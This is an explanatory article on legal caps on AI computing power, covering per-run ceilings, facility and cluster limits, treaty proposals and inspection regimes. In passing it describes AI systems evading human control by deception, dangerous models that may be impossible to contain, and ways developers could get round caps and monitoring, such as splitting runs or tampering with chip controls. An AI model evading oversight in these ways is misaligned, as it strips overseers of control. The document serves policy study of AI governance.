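# Caps on AI computing power: limiting a training run, a facility or an organization

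## What a compute cap can count

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use or hold for artificial intelligence. "Compute" covers both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs, and proposals differ in which of the two they limit. A per-run cap limits the calculation used to train one model. A per-facility cap limits the chips, their combined speed or their network capacity at one cluster or data center. A per-entity cap limits the total computing power that one organization owns or controls, either as an amount or as a share of everyone's combined total.

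All of these designs start from the observation that developers have improved AI largely by using more computation. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Chips became cheaper much more slowly than that, so most of the growth came from companies spending more on larger clusters.

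### What the chips are doing

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In *training*, a computer processes data and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. The first and usually largest stage is *pre-training*, which uses a broad range of text or other material. *Post-training* is any further training of a trained model. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the computer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. *Inference* means running the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

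People who measure training compute disagree about which stages to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advise regulators to count only pre-training. They report that post-training usually added about 1% to the total and, excluding a small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. They also report that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act instead counts the compute used for everything developers do to enhance a model before release, including generating synthetic training data. The 1% figure describes models up to 2024, and a rule that counts only pre-training will miss any growth in post-training since then.

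A single inference takes very little compute, but a popular model may answer hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, puts the total inference compute of a widely used model at up to several orders of magnitude more than its training compute. Sastry and colleagues cite older industry estimates that inference made up 80 to 90% of AI workloads.

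### Units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A count of FLOP measures the total work that goes into training a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware can work. The law-journal article compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled. By that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The two measures are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for either.

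Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Its successor, the H100, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s. An *H100-equivalent* is the amount of hardware that matches the computing speed of one H100. The unit is useful because companies own different kinds of chips, such as several generations of Nvidia's and perhaps Google's and Amazon's own designs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish what they use their chips for, and suggest converting each chip's computing power into a unit of this kind before adding it up.

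US export rules use *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which leaves its TPP unchanged. A FLOP count doesn't adjust for the length of the numbers, so a developer who trains in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic can use up a FLOP cap up to twice as fast on the same chips.

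### From chips to operations

One formula connects the hardware with the work:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

*Utilization* is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. It is below one because chips spend part of each second waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Heim and Koessler's A100 example omits utilization for simplicity. At 40% utilization, the same week yields about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

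Now take one H100 at 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilization. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so in a year the chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP.

An organization with a million such chips could perform 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP a year. If the law forbade any training run above 10^26 FLOP, the organization could still legally complete about 126 runs of exactly that size each year.

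That figure assumes that every chip spends the whole year on training, and no company would use its chips that way. The figure is also proportional to utilization, so it would be about 95 runs at 30% and about 158 at 50%. Dean and Larsen's illustrative company uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers, and leaves 7% idle. With that split, a million H100s could still do the equivalent of about 80 runs.

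About 7,900 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, and 100,000 can do it in 29 days. A developer would rather not wait a year, since better chips and methods will arrive in the meantime, but it could. A limit on chips therefore slows a run without capping its total computation, because the run can last longer. A limit on operations per run caps that total, but the developer can still own any number of chips and make any number of runs.

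Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set both kinds of threshold: 10^26 operations for training a model, and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data center with fast network links. The cluster threshold equals the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster at that threshold could have trained a model at the 10^26 threshold in about a month.

### Caps and triggers

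A company above the model threshold in that order had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. Neither number in the order prohibited any training. A threshold that imposes duties on whoever crosses it is a *trigger*, while a *cap* is a limit that no one may cross.

Most compute thresholds in force trigger duties for developers that cross them. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which had such a threshold, when he entered office, but the EU AI Act still has one at 10^25 operations. Above that line, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The newer American state laws on frontier AI impose similar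 duties. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) lists California's requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports, in force since January 2026, and Illinois's requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

A threshold that only triggers regulatory duties can still be expensive. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal safety bill that he attributes to the AI company Anthropic. The draft would treat every model above 10^25 FLOP as a frontier system (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026), and Sacks argued that the largest laboratories could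 absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms. A cap at the same number would go further and make it illegal to train today's leading models.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it only as an "initial filter", since a developer can easily estimate it before training starts, and then test the actual model to decide what precautions it needs. Under a cap, nobody trains or tests a model above the limit, so if the proxy was wrong about that model, the mistake is not corrected. Anyone who wants a cap has to argue that waiting for the tests is more dangerous than leaving such mistakes in place. The law-journal article supplies a premise for that argument by warning that models trained at greater scale may have dangerous abilities that evaluations fail to detect.

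A law can also prohibit AI systems based on their capabilities instead of the compute used to train them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition describes what people fear much more directly than a number of operations does. But it is harder for a regulator to apply before training, because a developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run in advance but can only forecast the model's capabilities.

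Dean and Larsen's plan instead limits the *share* of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. A company could comply while owning any number of chips, and it could still do a very large training run if the run fit within the 20%.

### Two outcomes to prevent

Caps are meant partly to prevent training runs that produce systems capable of catastrophe. The executive order's examples were systems that might help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. The reason to intervene at the training stage is that one copy of a finished model runs on far fewer chips than its training needed, and people can share or steal the parameters. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone would not protect against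 the most severe risks. A model might even do harm inside the company that trained it, before any release.

A model's prediction error falls along regular curves, called "scaling laws", as its training compute rises, but practical skills improve less regularly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. But for safety, complete success often seems to be what matters, since a recipe for a pathogen either works or does not.

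The other outcome is that one organization gathers enough computing power to dominate competitors, customers or, in the extreme case, governments. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe large concentrations of compute as an increasingly crucial economic and political resource, and warn that regulators, governments and companies could all abuse centralized control of it. Their warning is about compute governance itself. An authority that can grant or withhold chips holds the kind of power that a per-entity cap is supposed to break up.

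Addressing these fears requires limits on different quantities, because a training run is a single event, while a stock of chips provides continuing capacity. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per run, the organization with a million H100s could complete one permitted run in less than 1% of a year and spend the rest on inference, with an enormous number of copies of the model writing software, doing research or trying to persuade voters. It would have a hundred times the capacity of a rival with 10,000 chips without any run exceeding the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling to 10^25 would change little, since the organization would have time for 1,260 runs a year instead of 126. An owner of 7,900 chips has no prospect of dominating anyone by sheer volume, yet it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, and a run of that size is equally dangerous whoever makes it. Halving the owner's stock would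 only double the time the run takes. The draft treaties that set a ceiling on each run therefore address catastrophe from training, but addressing worries about who holds how many chips requires a limit on holdings.

### Why compute is a practical thing to regulate

The standard statement of the case dates from February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen that included employees of OpenAI, set compute beside the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Both of those copy at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to an encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed. Chips are physical objects, and the group argued that four properties make them governable:

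- **Detectable.** Training at the frontier took tens of thousands of chips in buildings as large as several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- **Excludable.** Whoever possesses a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, and computing power that one user is occupying is not available to another.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network bandwidth.
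- **Concentrated in supply.** TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market in designing data-center GPUs, the main type of AI chip.

The numbers are out of date. When the group wrote, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, and the figure in the dispute over Sacks's remarks, 10^27, is ten times that. If anything, larger clusters should be easier to find. The group also said the case would be weaker if training were spread over many data centers or lower-grade hardware.

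All four properties belong to the hardware, which leaves a gap in the argument that matters for the choice between caps. A satellite image may reveal a data center, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers, or how many FLOP one run consumed. Heim and colleagues note that clusters serving customers need constant internet traffic, while training clusters typically read data stored on site. An inspector could use such outside clues to tell training from inference, but not to add up the compute used in a run. For that, the regulator needs records from the developer or the data center's owner, which raises questions of privacy and trade secrets. As of 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standardized method for measuring a model's training compute. A per-facility cap can rely on what inspectors count at the site. A per-entity cap needs the same counts plus proof of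 who owns or controls the chips, and a per-run cap needs an honest account of what the chips did.

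## The case for capping a single training run

A cap on training runs depends on honest records more than the other caps do. Its supporters accept this drawback because the cap takes effect before a dangerous model exists. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the size of a run in advance. Supporters therefore argue that a government can prevent a dangerous system without knowing how to recognize one.

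The most detailed version of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce such a halt. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it is trained.

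By then, in their view, it may be too late. A companion post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, warns that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists. Even if its owner keeps it contained, governments would have to police inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues consider policing inference more invasive. If the model can do AI research, it might also find algorithms efficient enough to make limits on hardware useless. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that once a company has spent a great deal on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal or leak it.

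Compute predicts capability less precisely than this argument requires, as MIRI largely admits. Scaling laws track a model's prediction error, which means little until someone connects it to an ability such as doing AI research unaided. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving quickly. So a supporter of a cap can say that a run of 10^27 FLOP will probably produce a more capable model than a run of 10^24 FLOP with the same methods, but not what size of run would first produce a dangerous one. MIRI argues for stopping early, comparing the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

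A fixed number has diplomatic advantages too. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a word like "dangerous". It also makes accidental violations less likely, since a developer can check a planned run against the limit but might cross a capability threshold unexpectedly.

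### Proposed ceilings

MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer's government would have to report the run in advance and give the treaty's technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

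The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a little below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues expect models below that size to be safe with 2025 algorithms, but they want a margin because algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect. MIRI calls the choice a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence within that limit using pre-treaty methods.

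The lower threshold of 10^22 is meant to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach it, assuming they run at peak speed. At 40% utilization, the run would take about two and a half weeks, which makes an accident even less likely.

Existing models are harder to deal with. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. The treaty couldn't stop people from using those models, so it would limit how much anyone could change them by banning post-training above 10^23 FLOP. This limit is stricter for larger models. Up to 2024, post-training typically added 1% to the computing power used to train a model. The limit would allow that much for a model of 10^25 FLOP, but only a hundredth of the usual amount for a model of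 10^27 FLOP.

Aguirre (2025), in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, proposes a hard limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. That was more than any developer had used on a model when he wrote. Leading models now take roughly that much, so the cap would stop developers about where they are.

The two ceilings differ mainly because Aguirre wants his only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt civilization unless the limit is quite low, so other rules have to cover models below his ceiling. Companies would report the compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sort systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would have to register a system strong in two of these before training it. For a system strong in all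 three, the government would have to approve a safety and security plan before training. Before release, the developer would also need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays within authorized limits.

Developers of systems strong in all three would by default face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody proves fault. They could avoid it by showing that the system was safe and controllable, or that they had used less compute than a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the cap. An international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. *Close the Gates* (2023), an earlier version of Aguirre's essay, calls the systems that would still be permitted "very disruptive" but potentially manageable with good governance.

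*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a third proposal, which is mostly about enforcement. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware controls, chip records and laws that would let governments stop training runs above a threshold. The paper bases the threshold on compute because compute is objective, is already used in existing policy, and allows governments to act before uncontrollable capabilities appear. Runs below the threshold could continue, although under one of the proposed mechanisms each chip would have a budget of operations, and its owner would need a new license when that ran out.

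The paper doesn't commit to a specific threshold. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as an "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals often cite, but crossing that ceiling would only trigger closer scrutiny. The campaign group PauseAI, where one of the paper's eight authors works, has proposed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for international regulation, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals.

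*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues, puts more weight on who may train powerful models. Aguirre describes it as a plan to send all frontier development through a single international body, with outright bans instead of graduated restrictions. He endorses it but thinks it would take more political will than his own plan. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten, compares eight proposals and lists developer licenses and official approval before training among this plan's measures.

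Miotti and Bilge had each worked on earlier schemes with explicit numbers, which show how the parts of such a system can work together. Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed regulating models from 10^21 FLOP and, in a related paper, letting only a multinational consortium train above 10^24. Bilge's draft treaty would reserve runs above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and forbid anyone, including that laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. The consortium's and the laboratory's thresholds both act as caps on private companies, but only Bilge's higher number limits every developer.

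### The same numbers in law

Governments have used similar figures for a milder purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that laws have to identify which models pose the greatest dangers and so deserve a regulator's attention. The EU AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's revoked order set it at 10^26, and so does California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also used 10^26, but the governor vetoed it.

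The difference is clearest when different rules are applied to the same run. The table treats each figure as the total training compute for a new model and shows only the duties that follow from that amount.

| Training run | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve | No duty | No systemic-risk duties | No duty |
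| 5 × 10^24 FLOP (about gpt-oss-120B) | Banned | No duty | No systemic-risk duties | No duty |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Banned | Developer must register | Systemic-risk duties | No duty |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Banned | Developer must register | Systemic-risk duties | Frontier-model duties |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | Banned | Banned | Systemic-risk duties | Frontier-model duties |

MIRI's treaty would ban a run like gpt-oss-120B's, which is too small to trigger either law.

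Some proposals fall between a trigger and a cap. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with a compute threshold above which auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could then halt development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Large runs would remain legal by default, but a regulator could stop one without a new law.

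### The objection that compute is only a filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter before testing the model itself, but they think no better number is available. A model's architecture is hard to quantify, there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and the number of parameters tracks compute but is harder to monitor. They argue that regulators cannot predict what a particular model will be able to do from any number available before training. Even for a filter, they would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months.

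Industry has made a similar argument. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful capabilities and overload evaluators with large, benign ones. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but were divided on what role training compute should play.

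People who want a hard ceiling accept most of this criticism. MIRI's post cites Heim and Koessler when it lists the weaknesses of FLOP thresholds. But supporters of a ceiling reject the second stage, in which someone trains the model and then tests it. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can't detect kinds of failure nobody has thought of. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can significantly change a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

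That is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but tests still have some value. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti, who thinks that a model that can't complete a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. If he is right, tests could clear many of the models that a ceiling would forbid.

Whether that is good enough depends on what happens when the tests are wrong. Suppose a planned run has a probability *p* of producing a dangerous model, and that tests and safeguards would then prevent the harm with probability *d*. Let *B* be the benefit of a safe model and *L* the loss if the harm occurs. On average, it is better to allow the run and test the result if

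(1 − p) × B > p × (1 − d) × L.

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 90%, allowing the run is better as long as the loss is less than 990 times the benefit. A regulator worried about a costly cyberattack might well allow it. Someone who believes the loss would be human extinction will refuse even if the tests are very good, since no single model could be worth that much. The formula somewhat understates the case for the ceiling because it treats the benefit as permanently lost under a ban, while both MIRI and Aguirre would let the limit rise once developers could show that larger models were safe.

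Much of the disagreement is therefore about *d* and *L*, and the two sides can agree that compute is a crude proxy and still reach opposite conclusions. This defense explains why a ceiling might forbid some harmless models, but it doesn't address a dangerous model small enough to fall under the limit.

Scher and colleagues deal with small models by adding other rules. They would ban research that makes frontier training more efficient, and their list of approved techniques is meant to keep new methods out of the runs that inspectors monitor. MIRI expects compute to track capability more closely under such rules, since fewer other things would be changing. The treaty's technical body could also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for large, harmless models, such as those for self-driving cars or medical technology. The strictest of these proposals therefore relies on other rules and officials' judgment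 as well as compute. Its legal presumption against large runs, with exceptions decided by officials, is closer to Heim and Koessler's position than a flat ban would be, but unlike in their approach, the officials have to decide before the model exists.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would also use broad capability tests to update the threshold. They would test permitted models and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. A test that is too unreliable to clear a particular model may still be good enough to show that the threshold is out of date.

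### What a run ceiling leaves alone

Even the low ceiling in MIRI's treaty doesn't limit the number of runs. The organization with a million H100s could complete about 12,600 runs a year at 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each one and might eventually object. They would have no say over runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the same chips could complete more than a million of those a year. If danger can come from many modest models working together, or from what a developer learns from thousands of experiments, a run ceiling addresses it only indirectly.

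A cap on a single training run does not limit the size of the organization. MIRI's treaty would put all but very small clusters under inspection, but only to catch illegal training. Its articles on training and on gathering chips into monitored sites set no maximum on how many chips one owner may hold.

The treaty defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, so the ceiling doesn't cover running a finished model or getting more out of it with better prompts. Aguirre also wants to restrict how models run, so he proposes a separate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation used to produce a model's outputs.

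MIRI's proposed treaty would deliberately let people keep using models from before the treaty, including those above the ceiling, because MIRI wants to preserve the benefits of current AI and, when it chose its thresholds, did not believe that frontier models were yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Developers have since trained models with more compute. If the treaty took effect today, companies could keep running models trained with about a thousand times the compute legally allowed for a new one. By MIRI's own reasoning, the exemption is safe only if none of those models could cause a catastrophe through inference or automate much of AI research, and that becomes harder to assume with each new generation of models that developers finish before a treaty.

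## The case for capping a facility or cluster

A training run leaves little for an outsider to find except a file of parameters and some logs, and the developer can copy, hide or edit both. A per-facility cap limits what the building contains, so an inspector can check it at any time without knowing how the chips have been used.

A law can set a numerical limit on any hardware property that a verifier can measure, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several such properties. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AI chips are easier to control than enriched uranium because manufacturers can build security features into them.

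A limit on hardware also gives earlier warning than a limit on training runs. A developer with enough chips can start a forbidden run immediately, but a forbidden data center first needs land, power and thousands of chips from a few suppliers. An inspector could catch the violation during construction, before any training begins.

The drawback of capping hardware is that it addresses the danger less directly than capping a training run. The same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, and a simple limit on a site restricts both.

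### Four ways to write the limit

The most direct version limits a site's total speed in FLOP/s. A limit on the number of chips is easier to inspect, but it loosens whenever the owner buys better ones. By Aguirre's rough figures, about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips can run models as fast as 1,000 H100s, so a site could become ten times faster by upgrading the same number of chips. Counting in H100-equivalents prevents this, but as chips improve, a fixed speed limit covers ever smaller clusters, and Aguirre warns that it could eventually cover a single chip.

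A third version limits the network instead of the chips. When many chips train one model, each processes part of the data and works out how the parameters should change. The chips then have to combine their results, usually at every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, that means sending about 1.6 trillion bits, which takes 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). A run of 100,000 steps would spend 74 days on this exchange alone. A customer's question and the model's answer would cross the same link in a few millionths of a second.

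Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables, so that they can run existing models but cannot effectively train new ones together. Their draft treaty would also let the inspectors' technical body restrict memory bandwidth, processing speed, numerical precision and the delay between chips. They base the bandwidth proposal on 2025 algorithms, and it would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication between chips. Developers would also need to learn this to spread a training run across distant sites.

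Large models do not fit on one chip, so even inference needs fast links among a few chips. The *fixed-set* design therefore lets each chip communicate at high speed, but only with a fixed group of others. In Aguirre's version, every chip contains a list of the chips it may connect to, and the hardware blocks any other connection. Alternatively, two chips could connect only with permission from a "governor", which by default would be the company that sold them. A University of Cambridge news article uses "compute caps" to mean this kind of built-in limit on a chip's connections, which is narrower than the usual sense.

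Suppose a building contains 100,000 H100s in fixed groups of 64. The owner can serve customers with all of them, but the largest ordinary training run can use only 64. Of the four designs, this one restricts inference the least for a given limit on training. It also depends the most on the hardware, because an owner who can rewrite the lists can escape the cap. Scher and colleagues expect that controls able to withstand covert tampering by a competent government would take another two to five years to develop.

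### Sixteen chips

The same draft treaty gives the most precise definition of a cluster. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes).

The treaty treats chips as one cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The combined bandwidth between separate machines is above 25 Gbit/s.
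- Their owner has networked them to work on a task together.

Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, are therefore a covered cluster even if no cable connects them. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 newer chips, exceeds the threshold.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. The condition about joint work covers owners who use slower links. The memory test is meant to prevent a developer from splitting an illegal run among many clusters that are each under the cap. In the simplest split, each site must hold a whole copy of the model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes would hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. More elaborate methods can divide the model itself between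 sites, which makes this limit matter less.

Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together triggers monitoring. A cluster above that threshold may be any size if it is in a facility that its government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Outside those facilities, the threshold is a cap.

The monitoring would be strict. Governments would have 120 days to find their clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would then update a register of every chip's type, location and connections at least every 90 days. The technical body would have to approve each transfer of chips, with two weeks' notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had seen them destroyed. Inside the facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what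 the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Owners would keep their property. Large data centers could stay where they are, while the owner of a few dozen chips might have to send them to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

### Speed limits for sites and for models

President Biden's executive order set its cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, over 6,000 times MIRI's 16-chip threshold. Owners of clusters above the order's threshold had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. Machines counted as one cluster only if they were in the same data center and had links of more than 100 Gbit/s, so a company could count clusters in different cities separately.

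ControlAI, the campaign group whose staff wrote *A Narrow Path*, proposes requiring a license for cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, the speed of about 100 H100s. License holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. This threshold also only triggers requirements and doesn't cap computing power.

*A Narrow Path* seems to go further. Koopmanschap and Barten list it with a prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, but they classify this only as a limit on processing speed and don't specify whether it applies to a site or to one AI system. The limit more likely applies to sites, because ControlAI's license applies to data centers. If so, it is the clearest example of a true facility cap among these proposals.

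Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to a single AI system rather than a facility. Keep the Future Human defines a system's speed as the computation that goes into a model's next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, this roughly equals the speed of the cluster it runs on. But a data center with a speed of 10^21 FLOP/s could legally run ten separate systems at the limit. A single system spread over two data centers, each running it at 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would be illegal. Aguirre wants to limit how much thinking one AI system can do per second because this matters for a runaway to superintelligence even after training has finished.

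For sites, he proposes a lower threshold. Chips in a fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote governor to continue computing. The governor would receive information on how much computation the cluster had done, but not the data or the model.

### How long a run takes under a speed limit

Since a cap on hardware only slows a run, its effect depends on how long the run would take. The shortest time in which a site can complete one is

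minimum time = run ceiling ÷ (speed × utilization).

At full utilization, a site limited to 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one limited to 10^19 FLOP/s takes 3.2 years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. The time would be the same with 16-bit arithmetic at full utilization, because an H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

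The table uses that rate, 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, for clusters of different sizes. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, each time in the table would be 2.5 times as long.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 116 days | 32 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
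| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

The faster training methods improve, the less time a developer would be willing to spend on one run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, must train it on a site whose speed is capped by law, and can use only the methods available when training starts. Starting earlier allows more computation but means using older methods. If the run lasts *L* years, its value is proportional to *L* × 3^(−*L*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/ln 3, or about 11 months. On a site running at 10^19 FLOP/s and full utilization, such a run would use about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, well short of 10^27.

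Developers have no incentive to keep training runs short if algorithms stop improving. MIRI's research ban would therefore make a very slow illegal run more attractive, because a developer would lose much less by training for two or three years. Inspectors would still have to watch for long runs, even at very small sites.

*A Narrow Path* proposes measures that are meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In that time, a single site running at 10^19 FLOP/s could complete six runs of 10^27 FLOP, one after another. Waiting would therefore not be much of an obstacle, so the speed limit needs to be paired with a ceiling on the compute used in each run. One reader of the plan's announcement also objected that regulating and monitoring large data centers does not easily stop algorithmic progress.

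The limit of 16 chips makes sense only together with MIRI's much lower ceiling on training runs. If the only aim were to stop people from repeating the runs behind today's leading models, a regulator could allow many more chips, since the table shows that 16 would take two thousand years to match those models. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, so that the same model took 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 64 H100s would need about 50 years. With the lower ceiling, a limit of 16 might not stay strict enough for long. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall below a single chip in less than three years.

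### When the inspectors leave

If an agreement fails, a true cap on site size delays large training runs, while monitoring alone does not. Suppose a government expels the inspectors from a declared facility with 100,000 H100s. It could use the facility to exceed MIRI's run ceiling the same afternoon and reach 10^27 FLOP in four months. If the law had limited every site to 1,000 chips, with slow links between sites, a single site would need 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. To go faster, the government would first have to move chips or lay cables, which takes time and which other countries might notice.

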